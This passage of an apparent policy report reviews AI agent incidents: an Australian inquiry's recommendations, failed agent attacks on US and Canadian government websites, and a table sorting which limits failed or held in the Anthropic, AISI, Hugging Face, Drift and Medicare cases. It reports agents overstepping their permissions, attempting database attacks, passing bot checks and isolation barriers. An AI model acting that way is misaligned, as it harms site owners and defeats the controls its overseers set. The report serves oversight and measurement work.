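OpenAI has since added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. A parliamentary committee set up in August sent Albanese early advice on 12 October, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies, giving security agencies early access to models that companies train in Australia, and immediately reviewing the protections on the government's own data. That review would do most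 to prevent a repeat, since it would help against any intruder, including agents whose developers ignore Australian law.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate rapid review. It plans mandatory safety standards, a new regulator, and deadlines for reporting breaches. It will also consider making it a crime for developers to fail to prevent harm by their models. Police had not opened an investigation into the June breach because nobody had formally reported a crime.

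### Attempts that failed

Other government websites withstood similar requests. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a report for the non-profit research group Transluce, describes more than 200,000 requests that agents made to a US Department of Education website on 17 June. They included one crude attempt to make the site's database return information that an ordinary query would not. The attempt failed, and the department said it had seen no impact on its services.

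The agents were apparently trying to answer a question about school counsellors and harassment, taken from a public test for AI search tools. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", which suggests a link to OpenAI.

Agents looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911 sent 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada on two days in May and June, and 13 of those requests carried an attack. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute the requests to OpenAI, though the tactics resembled those in cases they do attribute to it. Nichols (2026) reports in *“No indication” AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt* that Canada's cyber agency found no sign of a breach and said that public websites routinely receive such requests.

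Ordinary website security stopped the attempts in both cases, though it is unclear which defence did so. The attacks were rudimentary, so this doesn't show that the sites would stop a more capable agent. Neither organisation appears to have changed anything as a result.

Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a later case in which agents running on models from several companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get past a US agency's registration and bot checks while answering test questions. The volunteers who reported the case could not confirm that any attempt succeeded.

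The agents were looking up health spending, school statistics and old divorce records, and none of these government websites was the target of a hacking exercise. An agency can't assume that an agent will stay within its permissions just because the task is harmless, particularly if the information is hard to find.

### Sorting the cases

Most of the cases involve several limits, some of which failed while others held.

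| Case | Missing or misconfigured | Present but passed | Held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | Block on internet access | Defences of three outside organisations | The registry's automatic removal of the malicious package |
| AISI's live tests | Limits on internet use, and live monitoring | None among AISI's main barriers | The maintainer's review of the code |
| Drift | Narrow permissions | Protection of the access tokens | None that prevented the theft |
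| Hugging Face | Some of the models' usual safeguards | Isolation from the internet and between agents | None that prevented the intrusion |
| Medicare portal | Some of the agent's usual safeguards | Restriction on private files | No sign of access to patient records |
| US and Canadian websites | None identified | None identified | Ordinary website security |

AISI's sandbox is not in the last column because no agent tried to get out of it, so we can't tell whether it would have stopped one. The same goes for the Medicare patient records, since it isn't clear whether the agent ever looked for them.

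In three of the six cases, the main failure was that people had left out a limit or set it up wrongly. This is mildly encouraging for governments, because they can check a network connection or narrow a token's permissions without any advance in AI research. In Anthropic's case, a working block on internet access would probably have protected all three organisations, whatever the models concluded about being in a simulation.

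The Hugging Face case is harder to answer because OpenAI is a wealthy company with expert staff, and its models still got past the isolation it had built for them. An agency that runs models of similar ability, with the same reduced safeguards, should expect a single barrier to fail eventually. It would need a second barrier that doesn't share the first one's software, and someone to respond when an agent starts testing either. These precautions matter less for the benefits agency if it uses a weaker model that can only return one of 20 request types.

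The limits that worked were mostly old and simple. A maintainer read a proposed change carefully, a registry scanned its packages, and websites rejected malformed requests. None of these checks depended on knowing that an AI agent was involved. But a maintainer who receives a thousand convincing proposals a week may eventually accept a bad one, so human review on its own will probably become less reliable as the number of agents grows.

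### How far incidents can serve as evidence

These cases show that certain failures are possible, but not how common they are. The rates from the tests vary too much to apply elsewhere. Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs led to an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's exercise, one run in 12 included an unsanctioned action, a rate nearly 2,000 times higher. This is probably mainly because AISI allowed internet access in every run and counted attempts as well as successful break-ins.

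At these rates, the benefits agency would expect its 100,000 letters a year to produce about four incidents on Anthropic's figures and about 8,000 on AISI's. Neither prediction is useful, because the agent's work doesn't involve breaking into anything, and it runs with its usual filters and without an open internet connection. But it also handles letters from people who may want to manipulate it, and neither test was designed to measure that risk.

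The public cases include only incidents that somebody noticed and chose to disclose. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that disclosure is still up to the companies. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but the company found it only in July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Other developers may have similar incidents in logs that nobody has reviewed.

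Selective reporting can also make limits look less effective than they are. If a barrier blocks 999 of 1,000 attempts to get past it, but only the successful attempt becomes public, the barrier will appear to have failed every time. Blocked attempts rarely make news. Cable and colleagues could study some only because public web services had kept the requests, and their data would not include attempts that agents made by other routes.

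Nobody has a count of the tasks that agents complete safely. The Defense Department has counted 1.1 million agent sessions on GenAI.mil, but no one can judge safety from that figure without knowing how many sessions went wrong. To find out, the department would have to search for failures, since an agent that reads a file it doesn't need may cause no visible harm.

Most of the evidence also comes from developers' research and testing. AISI is part of government, but it was testing models, not using them for office work. Governments owned the Medicare portal and the North American websites, but not the agents involved. None of these incidents shows how well a department controls agents it has given access to its own records. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, is closer, although there was no sign that an attacker had used it.

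It is also hard to separate the effect of a limit from other differences between cases. The Education Department's website may have withstood the agents because it was well built, or because the attempt was so crude. The AgentDojo tests made a controlled comparison by giving the same agent the same task many times, with and without a particular limit. These tests show more clearly whether a limit works, but they used simulated offices and invented data.

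Reactions to the incidents are even weaker evidence. Some US banks tightened their limits on AI agents in November 2026. That suggests they take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show that the new limits reduce harm. The change could become useful evidence if the banks recorded how many incidents and abandoned tasks they had before and after it.

METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Better investigations would help explain why agents misbehave, but estimating how often they do so also requires counting the runs without incidents.

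An agency could start with its own records. For each version of its agent, the benefits agency could publish the number of letters handled, requests the file store refused, refusals that blocked legitimate work, and files opened without authority. It would also have to plant forbidden requests to check that the software counts them. If the software refused only 90 of 100, the agency would know that the limit was faulty without waiting for an incident.
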